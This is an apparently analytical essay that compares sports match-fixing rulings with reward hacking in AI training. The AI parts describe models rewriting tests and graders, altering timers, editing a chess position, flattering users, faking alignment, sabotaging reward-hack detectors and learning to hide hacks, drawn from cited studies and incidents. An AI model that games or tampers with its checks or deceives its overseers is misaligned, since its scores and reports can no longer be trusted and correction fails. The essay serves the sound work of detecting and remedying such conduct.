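Developers who suspect that a model is signalling to its grader can submit the same work with and without the suspicious phrase and compare the marks to measure any advantage the phrase gives. If the marks don't change, the phrase may just be a habit, or it may be a signal that the grader ignores, which would make it a failed attempt like Köllerer's.

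### When a lock stops the model

Suppose a coding model tries to overwrite a test, gets an error because the file is locked, and then solves the task honestly. The attempt is as much evidence about the model as a successful overwrite would be, because only the lock stopped it. The developers can still use the score to measure the model's ability. If the model had dropped the plan before meeting any obstacle, that would count in its favour.

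Developers who look only for false scores will miss most attempts to corrupt the score. If a model tries to edit its tests in 2 percent of runs and locks on the tests stop nine in ten attempts, only 0.2 percent of runs will have a false score. The developers may conclude that the model rarely tries to cheat, and then use it somewhere without locks.

An accurate score also doesn't make a run safe to train on. Reinforcement learning often rewards the whole run, so a high score for the honest solution can reinforce the failed edit that came before it.

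### Three standards of proof

Once it is clear what the accuser has to prove, the judge needs to know how certain to be. Under the balance of probabilities standard, the accusation only has to be more likely true than false. Criminal courts in many countries require proof beyond reasonable doubt. CAS usually requires comfortable satisfaction, which falls between the two and has no fixed percentage.

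CAS panels reject the criminal standard of proof because sports bodies cannot search homes or force outsiders to testify, and match-fixers try to leave no trace. But panels usually want more than a balance of probabilities, because a long ban can end a career. Palermo and Williams note that some panels reach this middle standard by raising the balance of probabilities because the charge is serious, while others lower the reasonable doubt standard because evidence is hard to get.

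A sport can choose another standard in its rules. Tennis uses the balance of probabilities, and Köllerer argued that this would let the authorities remove players they disliked. CAS disagreed and held that match-fixing cases have no universal minimum standard. Panels often say they are more certain than the rules require. The panel that upheld David Savic's life ban for trying to pay another player to lose a set was comfortably satisfied of his guilt, although tennis's rules required less.

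In the bridge case, CAS described comfortable satisfaction as a sliding scale on which more serious allegations require more certainty. But seriousness is also a reason to require less, because panels justify using a lower standard than the criminal one partly by the importance of getting rid of corruption, which is greatest in the worst cases.

### Betting data and what happened on the pitch

UEFA's Betting Fraud Detection System compares betting odds with the odds a statistical model expects, and raises an alert when they differ too much. In June 2016 UEFA excluded the Albanian club Skënderbeu from the next Champions League after finding that more than 50 of the club's matches had manipulated results, as the Court of Arbitration for Sport (2018) recounts. The club appealed and lost. The court's panel treated the betting reports as valuable evidence if something else supported them, and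 here it had video of the players' conduct and an expert analysis of the betting.

The exclusion lasted one season, and UEFA had to show only that the club was directly or indirectly involved in fixing. Under its two-stage system, UEFA needs a specific breach of the rules before it can impose a longer punishment.

In the Pakruojo case, bettors staked large sums on the Lithuanian club losing to weaker teams by a certain number of goals. The Lithuanian federation's rule against "presumed" match-fixing allowed it to suspend a player whose behaviour in a match suggested involvement, if there was enough evidence that someone had fixed that match. Ibarrola, in *CAS 2015/A/4351, Vsl Pakruojo FK, Darius Jankauskas, Armas Mikaitis, Sigitas Olberkis*, calls this a "light" means of evidence.

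CAS upheld suspensions of eight to twelve months. It relied on the betting reports, on experts who had studied the players' behaviour on the pitch, and on the lack of a plausible innocent explanation. It denied that the rule punished mere suspicion, because the federation had to produce evidence and the players could answer it.

In the later Skënderbeu case about the Albanian federation's own penalties, a CAS panel said that suspicion might justify a provisional or administrative measure but not a final disciplinary one. This distinction is useful, but the *Pakruojo* suspensions don't fit it well, because missing most of a season punishes a player whatever the federation calls the measure.

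Video can connect a fix to a particular player, which the betting data alone could not do in Igor Labuts's case. It is good supporting evidence only if knowing about the bets hasn't biased the analysts, as the commission thought it had in Lucas Paquetá's case.

### Setting the threshold

The costs of the two possible errors determine how sure a judge should be. Let p be the probability that an accusation is true, F the cost of acting on a false accusation, and M the cost of failing to act on a true one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and not acting has an expected cost of pM. Acting is therefore better when

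pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + M).

If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a miss, the judge should act only when the probability of guilt is above 9/(9 + 1), or 90 percent. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, which is the balance of probabilities. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we read that as saying a false accusation is ten times as bad as a miss, the threshold is about 91 percent.

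The formula also shows why seriousness can raise or lower the threshold. A longer ban raises the threshold by increasing F, while a more damaging kind of corruption lowers it by increasing M.

Nobody can measure exactly how bad each error is. Still, a developer who is willing to act when 60 percent sure is treating a false accusation as only one and a half times as bad as a miss, and colleagues can argue about whether that ratio is right.

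### Why most flagged runs can be honest

The threshold applies to the probability that a particular accusation is true, which can be much lower than a detector's success rate suggests. Suppose a model hacks its reward in 2 percent of training runs, and a detector flags 90 percent of the hacked runs and 5 percent of the honest ones. The expected results in 10,000 runs are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
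|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hacked runs | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest runs | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All runs | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged runs, about 27 percent, are hacked. The detector rarely flags an honest run, but honest runs outnumber hacked ones 49 to 1.

How likely a flag is to be correct depends heavily on how common hacking is. If the model hacked 20 percent of runs, about 82 percent of the same detector's flags would be correct. A flag is therefore much more likely to be correct in an environment with a known loophole that the model has already used.

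A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Suppose a reviewer who doesn't know which runs the detector flagged condemns 80 percent of hacked runs and 2 percent of honest ones. Of the 670 flagged runs, the reviewer would condemn 144 hacked runs and about 10 honest ones, so a run that fails both checks is hacked about 94 percent of the time. If the reviewer knows about the flags and becomes suspicious enough to condemn 20 percent of the honest runs, that figure falls to about 60 percent. Betting alerts raise the same problem because most matches are honest, so CAS has good reason to want video as well.

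### Matching the standard to the decision

A developer might use the same evidence to decide whether to drop a run from the training data, retrain the model, or say publicly that the model cheats. These decisions need different thresholds because a mistake does more harm in some than in others. The ratios below are illustrative.

| Decision | Cost of a false accusation, compared with a miss | Act above |
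|---|---:|---:|
| Drop a run | One quarter | 20% |
| Retrain the model | Three times | 75% |
| Make a public claim about the model | Nine times | 90% |

Dropping a run from training does little harm, and keeping a hacked one may teach the model to hack again. A single flag is therefore enough reason to drop a run, even if the chance that it was hacked is only 27 percent. The developer would lose 490 honest runs, or 5 percent of them, to remove 180 of the 200 hacked ones. Someone should still look at a sample of the honest runs that the detector flags. If many are legitimate repairs to faulty tests, dropping them will give the model less practice at a useful skill.

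Retraining costs more and can damage other abilities or teach the model to avoid the detector. Something like comfortable satisfaction is suitable here, but the question is whether the model has a tendency to hack, which a developer can establish without proving that any particular run was hacked. If the detector's error rates are right, the share of runs that are hacked is

(share flagged − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05).

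With 6.7 percent of runs flagged, the estimated hacking rate is 2 percent. But this estimate is sensitive to the detector's false positive rate. If the detector flags 6.7 percent of honest runs instead of 5 percent, a model that never hacks would produce the same 670 flags.

Checking some flagged runs by hand gives a firmer answer. If careful reviewers examine 100 randomly chosen flagged runs and find hacking in 27, the true share among flagged runs is probably between 19 and 36 percent. If the detector catches 90 percent of hacks, the model hacks in about 1.4 to 2.7 percent of all runs. That would justify retraining if the developer considers that rate too high.

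A public claim needs the strongest evidence, because other people may stop using the model or repeat the accusation without its caveats. A claim that the model cheated in a particular run requires proof about that run, and 27 percent is far too low. A claim about how often it cheats requires a checked sample, and should make clear whether the figure includes failed attempts.

A claim that a model doesn't cheat needs evidence too. If reviewers examine 300 random runs and find no hacking, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent.

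## Choose between changing the rule, voiding the score and correcting the contestant

A developer can have enough evidence to discard a score but too little to accuse the model that received it. Similarly, a sports federation may cancel a result without having grounds to punish the athlete who benefited.

### Four races in Slovenia

Vanessa Vanakorn, better known as the pop violinist Vanessa-Mae, wanted to ski for Thailand at the 2014 Winter Olympics. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Vanessa Vanakorn v. Fédération Internationale de Ski (FIS)*, she entered her first international race in November 2013 and had until 20 January to get down to 140 FIS points, where lower is better. Her five best results averaged about 231.

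Her team arranged for a Slovenian club to hold four giant slalom races at Krvavec in the last few days, and she paid the club €6,055. FIS approved the races and put them on its calendar. One of them was officially the Thai junior championship, although Vanakorn was 35 and the only Thai in it. Many skiers left because of the weather, and only seven raced on the last day. She finished just inside the limit and came last in the Olympic giant slalom a month later.

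The official results from Krvavec gave fourth place in both of the last day's races to a skier who had already left. They also listed three skiers who never started as having started but not finished. The list of competitors affects how many points each skier gets, and FIS argued that all these errors had helped Vanakorn.

A FIS panel banned Vanakorn for four years and five officials for one year each. The FIS council then cancelled the results of all four races, which cost her the points that had qualified her. She appealed against both decisions. In June 2015 CAS overturned her ban but let the cancellation stand.

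To ban Vanessa Vanakorn, FIS needed evidence that she had manipulated the races, and it had none that satisfied the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). Some skiers had been told to ski slowly, but nobody showed that the instructions came from her or her team. The CAS panel thought the officials might have been starstruck and favoured her of their own accord. To cancel the results, FIS only had to show that officials had tainted the races. The court's press summary, *Vanessa Vanakorn (Mae) Appeal* (2015), calls the races "so defective" that the results could not stand, even though Vanakorn was not guilty.

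CAS reached the second conclusion by an awkward route. It could not tell whether manipulation by the organisers had caused the errors in the results. But FIS's findings against the five officials were final because they had not appealed, so the council could rely on those findings to cancel the races. A federation would be better off with a rule that lets it cancel a result because the record is wrong, whoever was at fault.

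The panel held that if anything deserved blame, it was FIS's own system, which lets athletes pay for races that exist only to help them qualify. It also raised a third possible response, asking whether FIS should supervise such races more closely.

FIS's *Statement regarding Vanessa Mae* later withdrew the accusations as unjustified, and the federation paid her damages, according to Euronews' *FIS pay damages to violinist turned skier Mae* (2016). The statement says CAS found that she and her team had not manipulated the races in any way. But the CAS panel also wrote that it could not rule out manipulation and that other explanations were equally plausible. FIS was still right to withdraw the accusations, because it had made them publicly and couldn't prove them.

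### Exclusion without fault

Sports bodies also sometimes exclude a contestant without proving that it was at fault. The Europa League uses the same test that kept Skënderbeu out of the Champions League. The test covers a club's involvement in match-fixing since April 2007, as UEFA explains. UEFA excluded the Turkish club Sivasspor from the 2014–15 competition over domestic matches in the 2010–11 season, and CAS upheld the exclusion. Sivasspor was responsible for what its president, a board member and players had done, whether or not it was at fault or had gained anything.

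Excluding a club is harsh on players and supporters who knew nothing of the wrongdoing. But a club can act only through people, so it could escape almost any rule that required proof of the club's own fault. The exclusion also keeps a competition free of clubs whose matches people have reason to distrust, which is a different purpose from punishment.

CAS has limited this kind of liability. The Asian confederation refused to admit the Cambodian champions, Phnom Penh, to a 2017 competition because coaches had conspired to get another coach dismissed, with players faking injuries and playing below their ability. CAS overturned the refusal because the coaches had acted for themselves and the club was the victim of their scheme.

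A developer can likewise withdraw a model from use without deciding whether the model is to blame. If an outsider has planted examples that make a coding model insert security flaws, users need protection from those flaws whatever the model's aim. The Phnom Penh exception doesn't apply here, because that club could dismiss its coaches and play on, while the planted behaviour is part of the model. The model remains dangerous even if we think of it as the victim.

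### Matching the repair to the fault

Sports bodies change a rule when it rewards the wrong thing, as badminton did with its second draw and the NBA with its lottery. They cancel or replay a match when the result is unreliable, as FIFA did after the referee Joseph Lamptey awarded a false penalty, and they ban or fine people who broke the rules. AI developers have a fourth main response, securing the scorer, which is a separate job from changing what it rewards.

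| What the judge has found | First response | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring rule rewards the wrong thing | Change the rule | Habits that the model learned under the old rule |
| The model can alter the tests, the sensor or the record | Secure the scorer | Attempts that now fail |
| A run has a false or misleading score | Drop the run or mark it down | Hacked runs that nobody detected |
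| The model hacks in many different settings | Retrain the model | The loophole that taught it to hack |

One episode may need several of these remedies. The trained CoastRunners boat would have kept circling if only the scoring rule had changed, and retraining it under the old rule would have taught it to circle again. So it makes sense to repair the rule or secure the scorer before retraining.

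### Marking down suspect runs

Developers can't always find or close a loophole before training, so some researchers try to limit what a model learns from it. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models on programming problems and deliberately let them rewrite the tests. An answer earned 0.5 points if the code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test.

For about the first ten training steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but so clumsily that their own programs failed the new versions. They then tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. After about 25 steps they went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that the tests checked nothing.

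Whether and how soon a model went back to hacking depended on how often honest solutions earned a reward. On easier problems, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Meta's Llama-3.2-3B still went back to hacking. When Wu and Tang capped the number of correct solutions that counted in each training step, hacking returned sooner with lower caps. Developers may therefore be able to reduce hacking by choosing tasks that a model has a fair chance of solving.

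Wu and Tang propose a method called Advantage Modification, which lowers the rewards of suspect attempts before training compares them with other attempts at the same problem. In their training procedure, the model tries each problem 16 times, and the attempts that score above the group's average are made more likely. An attempt's "advantage" is the amount by which it beats that average, scaled by how much the scores vary.

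To identify suspect attempts, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with coding. In each pair, one sentence expressed an intention to take a shortcut and the other an intention to do the job properly. They used 60 pairs to find a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguished the two kinds of sentence, and the other 20 to check it. They then gave each attempt a shortcut score based on how far the model's activity lay in that direction.

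Let r be an attempt's reward, and let z be roughly the number of standard deviations by which its shortcut score exceeds the group's average. If z is above zero, the more successful version of the method replaces r with

r′ = r × (1 − 2σ(z)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Other attempts keep their reward. Since σ(z) is 0.5 at zero and rises towards 1, an attempt barely above the average loses its whole reward. At one standard deviation above, a reward of 3.5 becomes about −1.6, so the attempt is penalised rather than just rewarded less. The same penalty applies to honest attempts with above-average shortcut scores.

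The table compares the results after training. The hack rate is the share of new problems on which the model rewrote the tests when it could. The share solved comes from separate trials in which the model had no way to rewrite the tests.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: hack rate | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hack rate | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Could edit tests, no countermeasure | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
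| Could edit tests, penalty from an AI judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Could edit tests, Advantage Modification | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Could not edit tests | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Advantage Modification removed at least three quarters of the hacking, and it worked about as well on two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. But models that could not edit the tests during training (last row) hacked least and solved the most problems, and Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access is generally simpler. Their method would be more useful where nobody can restrict access to the scorer, such as when a model flatters human raters, but they tested it only on cases where the model rewrote the tests.

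### Screening experience before learning from it

Opryshko and colleagues propose Modification-Considering Value Learning, a method that tries to stop an agent from learning a hack. It is therefore closer to dropping a run than to retraining a model that already hacks.

The method is for agents that learn to predict rewards and to estimate how valuable each action is. When a new reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the agent makes two copies of itself. One trains briefly with the new experience, and the other trains for just as long without it. The agent then estimates how well each copy would do, using the reward predictions and value estimates it had before making the copies. If the estimate is lower for the copy trained with the new experience, the agent discards that experience.

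In one test, an agent is supposed to push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a false bonus of 5 points. An ordinary agent learns to collect the bonus repeatedly, which pushes the box down. The screening agent predicts that learning from the bonus would make it worse at moving the box up, so it discards the experience. In another version, where collecting the bonus doesn't interfere with moving the box, the screening agent accepts it. The method can distinguish harmless bonuses from harmful ones, at least in this small world.

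Across four grid worlds and three simulated robots, the screening agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the agent's estimates are always within ε of the true performance, accepting an experience can't produce a copy more than 2ε worse than the copy without it. They don't prove that ε will be small.

The agent also needs some early experience without hacking, or it can't tell a hack from progress. For the grid worlds, the researchers collected this experience in copies of the environments with the loophole removed. Developers who know how to remove a loophole could often remove it from the real training too. The robots are a more useful case, because they needed no special version: random early movements were unlikely to trigger the false bonuses.

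More seriously, the method protects whatever the agent already values. If those values are wrong, the agent may discard the experience that would have corrected them. Developers who want to remain able to correct a system should be wary of letting it veto its own training.

### What hacking teaches a model

How urgently a model needs retraining depends on what else it learned along with the hack. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues studied the path from gaming to tampering. They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded it first for agreeing with a user's politics, and later for flattery and for altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to a copy of the program that calculated its reward, access it had never had in training.

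The model changed that program in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also changed the tests that might have exposed the edit. (Turner's figure of eight presumably comes from a narrower count.) A model that had not gone through the series never changed the program in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so the earlier tasks clearly made tampering more likely, though it stayed rare.

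*School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Taylor and colleagues, tested the effect of training a model on milder conduct. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to imitate just over 1,000 examples of an assistant exploiting a scoring method on small, harmless tasks, for instance by filling a text with the words that the grader counts. The model then exploited scoring methods in new tasks and, when given a choice of graders, tended to choose those who knew less.

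GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers to about 12 percent of a set of unrelated questions. These included fantasies about becoming a dictator and attempts to avoid being shut down. The effect was weaker in smaller models, and training on the coding examples alone did not produce it. Every example in the main training set was a hack, and the model learned by imitation rather than from rewards, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often this effect occurs in ordinary training.

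Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues, came closer to real conditions. The researchers first gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the training of Anthropic's Claude models, choosing tasks they knew were open to these cheats. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to do worse on tests of unrelated misconduct.

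Nobody had trained the model to deceive or to sabotage work, but when the researchers asked it simple questions such as what its goals were, about half the time its private reasoning showed a plan to appear aligned. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts. The detectors it produced were only about 65 percent as effective as those from a normal model.

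After standard safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who had checked only the chats would have thought the training had fixed the model. Safety training on a wider range of situations worked better, as did preventing the hacking.

These experiments don't show that models always learn worse lessons from tampering than from gaming. The examples in *School of Reward Hacks* were mostly gaming, yet they had wide effects on GPT-4.1. A fair comparison would vary only the class of conduct and keep the model, the tasks and the training the same, and none of the three studies did this.

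The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues goes further, describing reward hacking as highly generalisable because a model that exploits one evaluator learns to treat satisfying the evaluator as a separate goal from doing the task. This is plausible, but Wu and Tang's results give a reason for caution. As their two models learned to rewrite tests, the internal signal for taking shortcuts rose sharply, while the signal for deception rose only a little. Small models may therefore learn to rewrite tests without becoming much more deceptive. This evidence is indirect, because Wu and Tang did not test how their models behaved outside coding.

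### Giving permission

In some training runs, Anthropic's researchers told the model to hack whenever it could and said that this would help them understand their training tasks. The model still learned to hack more than 99 percent of the time, but its wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent. Telling the model only that its task was to make the grading program pass also helped. Forbidding the hacks did not help, since a model that learned to hack despite the prohibition still became misaligned in other ways.

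The researchers call this inoculation prompting. Their explanation is that a model has read much text in which people who cheat also lie and betray others. Rewarding the model for forbidden cheating may therefore strengthen that whole pattern of behaviour. The same act fits the pattern much less well when the developers have asked for it.

Tan and colleagues (2025) showed a similar effect with a harmless example in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with an added instruction to speak Spanish. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English but still used capitals. The instruction already led the model to answer in Spanish, so training did less to make Spanish a general habit.

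At first sight this looks like a sport legalising a tactic, because in both cases permission changes what the act means. Baseball's deliberate walks once exploited a rule but are now an accepted part of the game, so a pitcher who throws one isn't practising dishonesty.

But a sport that legalises a tactic expects to see it in matches, while developers who use inoculation prompting still don't want the model to rewrite tests in ordinary use. They are more like a coach who orders players to foul in practice so that their teammates learn to cope with it. The players know that the order ends with the session, but developers have to check that the model stops hacking once the permission is removed.

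Permission also doesn't make the score more accurate. A program that passes because the model rewrote the tests may still be broken, even if the developers told the model to rewrite them. Inoculation prompting therefore limits the damage a loophole does to the model, but the developers still have to find and close the loophole. Anthropic said it had begun using a version of the method when training Claude, which makes sense as a backup for loopholes nobody has noticed.

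### Why a penalty works differently in training

A ban protects a competition by removing a player, and it may deter others, even if it doesn't change the player. When Mohammad Amir returned to international cricket in 2016, he was as able to bowl a deliberate no-ball as he had been before his ban. Training, by contrast, changes the model with every attempt it rewards, including hacked attempts that nobody noticed.

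The same simple condition describes when cheating pays in both settings. Let g be the extra reward from an undetected hack, compared with an honest attempt. Let P be the amount by which a detected hack scores below an honest attempt, and q the chance of detection. Hacking pays on average when

(1 − q)g > qP.

If an undetected hack gains 3 points and a detected one loses 1, hacking raises the expected score unless the developers catch at least 75 percent of hacks. If they catch 90 percent, hacking lowers the expected score even when the penalty is just over a third of a point.

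An athlete can work this out before deciding whether to cheat, and can be deterred by hearing what happened to Daniel Köllerer. Training will tend to make a model hack more often if hacking raises its reward on average, even if the model never works this out. The condition also applies to each kind of hack separately, so a high overall detection rate doesn't help with a kind that the detector usually misses.

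Dropping a detected run has a weakness here, because it sets P to zero. The model loses the reward for that run, but undetected hacks still earn reward. In the earlier example, the detector catches 180 of 200 hacked runs. If only 50 of the honest runs solve a hard task, and the detector wrongly removes two or three of these, the 20 remaining hacks make up about 30 percent of the successful runs that training rewards. Without the detector, hacks would make up 80 percent, so dropping detected runs greatly reduces their share but doesn't remove the incentive to hack.

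A penalty can discourage hacking, but it will also fall on some honest runs that the detector wrongly flags. A large enough penalty could discourage a model from repairing faulty tests or trying unusual solutions. Because only detected hacks are penalised, the model can also learn to hide its hacking instead of stopping. Developers should therefore keep some checks out of training and use them only to measure what the model does.

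Late discovery also makes hacking harder to correct in AI training than in sport. Anti-doping bodies can keep samples for up to ten years, test them again with better methods and take back a medal. Developers can recheck old runs too, but removing a false reward from the records doesn't remove what the model learned from it, or from the later runs it influenced. They may have to use a remedy that no sports tribunal has, which is to restore a copy of the model saved before the hacking began and train it again.

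## Classify four documented AI episodes

In April 2025 OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because an update had made it flatter its users. That case is hard to classify because the criteria conflict. They conflict less in the other three episodes, which involve a racing boat, a set of altered timers and graders, and a rewritten chess position.

### The boat that circled

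The CoastRunners agent drove round a lagoon hitting targets and still outscored human players. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game gave no direct reward for progress along the course.

This episode is specification gaming without misconduct. The agent received only a reward, so it had no instruction to break. Every hit happened and the game counted it correctly, so the agent raised its score only through real events. There is no sign that it circled in order to score points. The researchers learned nothing about racing from its high score.

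OpenAI proposed three remedies. The agent could imitate human players, who mostly try to finish. People could judge some of its runs, and a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough. Or the agent could train on many racing games and infer that the goal is to finish. All three remedies are still open to the same kind of failure. People also judged the robot hand that hovered in front of the camera, and OpenAI warned that an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as minor even where it is dangerous.

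The obvious fix is to reward finishing, but the reward has to be large enough. Suppose circling earns 100 points a minute for ten minutes, while finishing ends the run after three. Circling is worth 1,000 points, so a 500-point bonus for finishing won't change the agent's behaviour unless the agent can also collect more than 500 points on the way. Dharna and colleagues add that with a slightly different layout and no lagoon, the agent would probably not have learned to circle, in which case the same scoring rule could have looked sound.

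### Altered timers and graders

In June 2025 the evaluation organisation METR published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which describes a task where OpenAI's o3 had to make a program run faster. The model took the correct answer that the grading program had already computed and interfered with how the grader measured time.

METR detected attempts to hack in 39 of o3's 128 runs (about 30 percent) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs (about 0.7 percent) on HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR suggests the rates differ because models working on RE-Bench could see the whole scoring program. On one RE-Bench task, o3 hacked in every run.

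Permission is easy to decide here because no competent programmer would think that interfering with a clock makes a program faster. The limit drawn from *Pobeda* therefore applies even if nobody mentioned the clock.

The causal path varies more. A second clock would show that the program was no faster, so the false time is measurement tampering. Taking the grader's answer is different because it leaves the grader unchanged, as finding an answer key would. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of weaknesses in AI testing, notes that METR's cases also include exploiting visible tests, which is usually specification gaming. So "reward hacking" in METR's report covers both measurement tampering and specification gaming.

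As for intent, METR asked o3 ten times whether its approach matched what the user wanted, and o3 answered no every time. These answers, like Claude Opus 4.7's later ones, are weak evidence of what the model recognised while working.

METR also varied the instructions on one task. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results:

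- with the original prompt, the model hacked in 80 percent of runs
- when asked not to cheat, also 80 percent
- when asked not to reward hack, 70 percent
- when told that the work would help research on Alzheimer's disease, 70 percent
- when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended, 95 percent

These rates are all multiples of five. If each comes from 20 runs, the gap between 80 and 95 percent is only three runs, and I would not draw any conclusion from it.

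Larger experiments give firmer evidence that such requests do little. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted optional shortcuts in the data for three modelling tasks and ran seven AI agents on them. A rule against relying on the shortcuts lowered the hacking rate only from about 60 to 54 percent. Even a prohibition that fails is useful to a judge, because it rules out the possibility that the model misunderstood what was allowed.

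The right response to METR's cases is to void the affected runs and put the clock and the grader's answers out of the model's reach. The problem continued after o3, and Rogero reports that in June 2026 METR found GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated on the same set-up.

### The rewritten chess position

Palisade Research, a group that demonstrates risky AI behaviour, told language models to win against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any of them. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (Bondarenko et al., 2025) explains that the models could run commands on the computer that hosted the game, where a file stored the current position. In the first published results, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 percent of games and DeepSeek's R1 in 11 percent, without any hint from the researchers. o1-preview won by cheating in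 6 percent. In the best-known runs, it rewrote the position so that Stockfish was hopelessly behind and resigned. Prasad and colleagues mention other attempts that replaced the engine with a dummy.

Nobody had told the models to leave the file alone. The rules of chess forbid players to put the pieces wherever they like, as every chess player knows. But a model with access to a command line might have interpreted the task as a hacking exercise in which it was meant to change the file. The breach is therefore a little less certain than with METR's clock.

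The result is false as a record of a chess game. Anyone can replay the legal moves on another board and see that the model was not winning. Chess has rules that exist outside any particular program, so the difficulty with the Super Mario bug doesn't arise here.

The evidence of intent is fairly good. In one run, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly. The older models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. If cheating becomes more common when honest play looks hopeless, it is probably aimed at winning, although the hint may also have suggested to the models that the researchers expected them to cheat.

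Most attempts failed, but that does not excuse them, just as other players' refusals did not excuse Daniel Köllerer. The researchers should count the attempts, void the wins and store the position where the model cannot change it. Because they set a nearly impossible task, the 37 percent figure does not estimate how often the model would cheat at ordinary work.

### The update that flattered

OpenAI released its GPT-4o update on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT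 each week.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery.

For example, suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. With the ratings weighted at 0.3, the honest reply wins by 9.5 to 8.7. If a second new signal gives the same scores as the ratings and has the same weight, the flattering reply wins by 11.4 to 11, a problem that testing each new signal separately would have missed.

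OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged the flattery. But training rewarded it, like a league that forbids tanking and gives the best draft picks to the losing teams. It is unclear how much of the document's guidance reached the model through its other rewards.

The causal path depends on what a thumbs-up is meant to measure. Users read the replies and rated them as they wished, and the system counted the ratings. Those ratings were accurate if they were meant to measure whether people liked a reply. If they were meant to measure whether the reply was any good, flattery made them less accurate, and the fixed-outcome test points to tampering.

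OpenAI leaned towards the second meaning, since it wrote that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Specification gaming is still the better verdict, because OpenAI chose to reward users' approval even though approval can favour agreeable answers, and nobody hid anything from the users or altered their votes. There was no test file to lock, so the remedy is to give the ratings less weight or ask a better question.

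Nothing published shows that the model aimed at approval. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend testing for flattery by putting the same question to a model from users with opposite opinions, and scoring agreement separately from correctness. If a model endorses 70 of 100 false claims when the user believes them and 30 when the user rejects them, the user's opinion accounts for the difference of 40. That would establish flattery, but not whether it came from a habit learned in training or a wish to please. To distinguish the two, developers would also have to vary whether the user could rate the reply, as in the test that varies whether edited tests count.

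The conduct involved no forged record and no known plan, but it reached far more people than the altered clocks or the chess position did, including some who were asking for personal advice. A judge ranking the episodes by harm would put this one at the top, even though it would be near the bottom if ranked by how the score came about.

Much of the fault lies with the organiser, OpenAI. Its tests of behaviour generally had good results, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was whether users were pleased. It therefore could not detect excessive flattery, just as the CoastRunners score could not detect an unfinished race.

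By football's grades for tackles, the release was careless and arguably reckless, since staff had already discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o. In response, OpenAI added tests for flattery and promised that behaviour problems could block a release even when other metrics look good. OpenAI was right to restore the old model, whether or not the new one was at fault.

| Episode | Permitted? | Causal path | Evidence of intent | Effect | Verdict | Response |
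|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing boat | Nothing forbade it | Real hits, counted correctly | None | High score, unfinished race | Specification gaming | Change the reward and retrain |
| METR's timers and graders | No | Altered clocks; also leaked answers and visible tests | Moderate | False or uninformative scores | Tampering where the model altered the clock or grader; otherwise gaming | Void the runs, secure the scorer |
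| Chess position | No, though a hacking exercise would differ | Altered position or engine | Fairly strong | A few false wins, many failed attempts | Tampering and attempted tampering | Void the wins, secure the position |
| GPT-4o flattery | Discouraged in writing, rewarded in training | Real ratings, swayed by flattery | None published | Bad advice to many users | Specification gaming, with fault on the developer's side | Restore the old model, change the rewards, add tests |

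### Classifications by what the system exploits

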